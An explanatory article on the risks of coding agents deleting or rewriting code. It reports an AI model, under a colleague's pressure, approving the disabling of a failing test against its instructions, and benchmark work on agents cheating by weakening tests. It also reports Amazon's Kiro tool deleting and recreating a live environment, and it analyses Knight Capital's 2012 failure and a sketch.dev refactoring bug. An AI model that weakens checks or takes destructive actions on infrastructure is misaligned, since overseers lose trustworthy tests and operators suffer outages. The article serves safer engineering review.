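A model can help catch cheating by reading the changes to tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems that are easy to cheat on, compared ways of detecting it. A model judge was very effective in clear cases, while adding hidden tests helped little. The problems are small, so a judge may find it harder to spot a weakened test among hundreds of legitimate edits.

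A model that can approve changes may also give in to pressure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, working in a simulated software team, refused to approve disabling a test because the team would be shipping "a checker with no tests at all". A colleague then asked to disable only the failing line. The model approved, although its instructions forbade changes to tests, and the colleague merged the change. One simulated conversation doesn't give a failure rate, but it is a reason to let only a person or a fixed rule approve weakened tests.

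### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented failure involving leftover code predates coding agents. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its software ran a function that the company had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, gives its account of the failure in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

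Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Its Power Peg function used a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without limit if it was switched on.

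In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes.

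From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left those servers with the old code, so the same flag switched on Power Peg there too.

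Power Peg was unused, but it wasn't dead code, because a flag could still activate it. A tool that deletes only provably dead code would have kept it. The 2005 refactoring broke code nobody was running, so tests of the features in use would not have revealed the fault. Even a proof that the 2012 source code was correct would have missed the problem, because the eighth server ran a different version.

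Undoing a faulty cleanup by restoring the old code is safe only if the rest of the system still treats that code as it did before the deletion. Knight's rollback caused harm because the company had given the flag a new meaning in the meantime. A new flag name would probably have prevented both the original failure and the harm from the rollback, because the old code would not have responded to it.

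### Outages linked to coding agents

No outage from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent's deletion or rewrite of code broke a live system has a public record as detailed as Knight's. The clearest case is a failure at sketch.dev, which Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) summarizes in a few sentences. A language model was refactoring code, and while moving a block from one file to another, it changed a `break` to a `continue`. The error can be pictured with a loop like this one, which is an illustration and not the company's code:

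```python
while True:
    item, error = fetch_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break       # after the move: continue
    process(item)
```

With `break`, the program logs the error and leaves the loop, but with `continue`, it returns to the top of the loop and logs the error endlessly if the error persists. At sketch.dev, the endless loop crashed the system.

A reviewer can easily miss an altered word in a moved block, because the diff shows the move as one long deletion and one long addition. Comparing the deleted and added blocks automatically would have revealed it. A test of the error case would also have worked, if the error persisted and the test had a time limit. The original code was correct and already in use, so running both versions on an input that triggers the error would have exposed the difference too.

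Reports about Amazon are harder to interpret. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, quotes the *Financial Times* on a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator for Amazon's cloud customers. Engineers had let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers and settings in which a program runs, so Kiro's action was a destructive operation on live infrastructure rather than a failed simplification of source code.

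Amazon later held an internal meeting about several outages, and a briefing note listed the use of generative AI among the contributing factors. A spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI and none involved AI-generated code (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, 2026). Neither account includes the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a test, a review or a restriction on the tool's permissions would have prevented the damage.

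### Cases that never reach the record

Incident reports usually cover failures that were visible and that somebody traced to a cause. If an agent deletes a rarely used check, the program may run for years before anyone needs it, and by then nobody may connect the failure with the cleanup. People also don't write incident reports about deletions that worked. A failure rate therefore can't be calculated from a list of outages, which gives neither the number of faulty deletions nor the total number of deletions.

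Reporters are more likely to cover an outage that involves an AI tool than a similar mistake by an engineer, while companies have reasons to describe the tool's role as small. Leftover code that slows every later change without causing an outage doesn't appear in incident reports. Knight's loss is a strong argument for deleting old code, and sketch.dev's crash is a strong argument for checking rewrites, but the two cases can't show whether cleaning up a typical codebase makes it safer or riskier.
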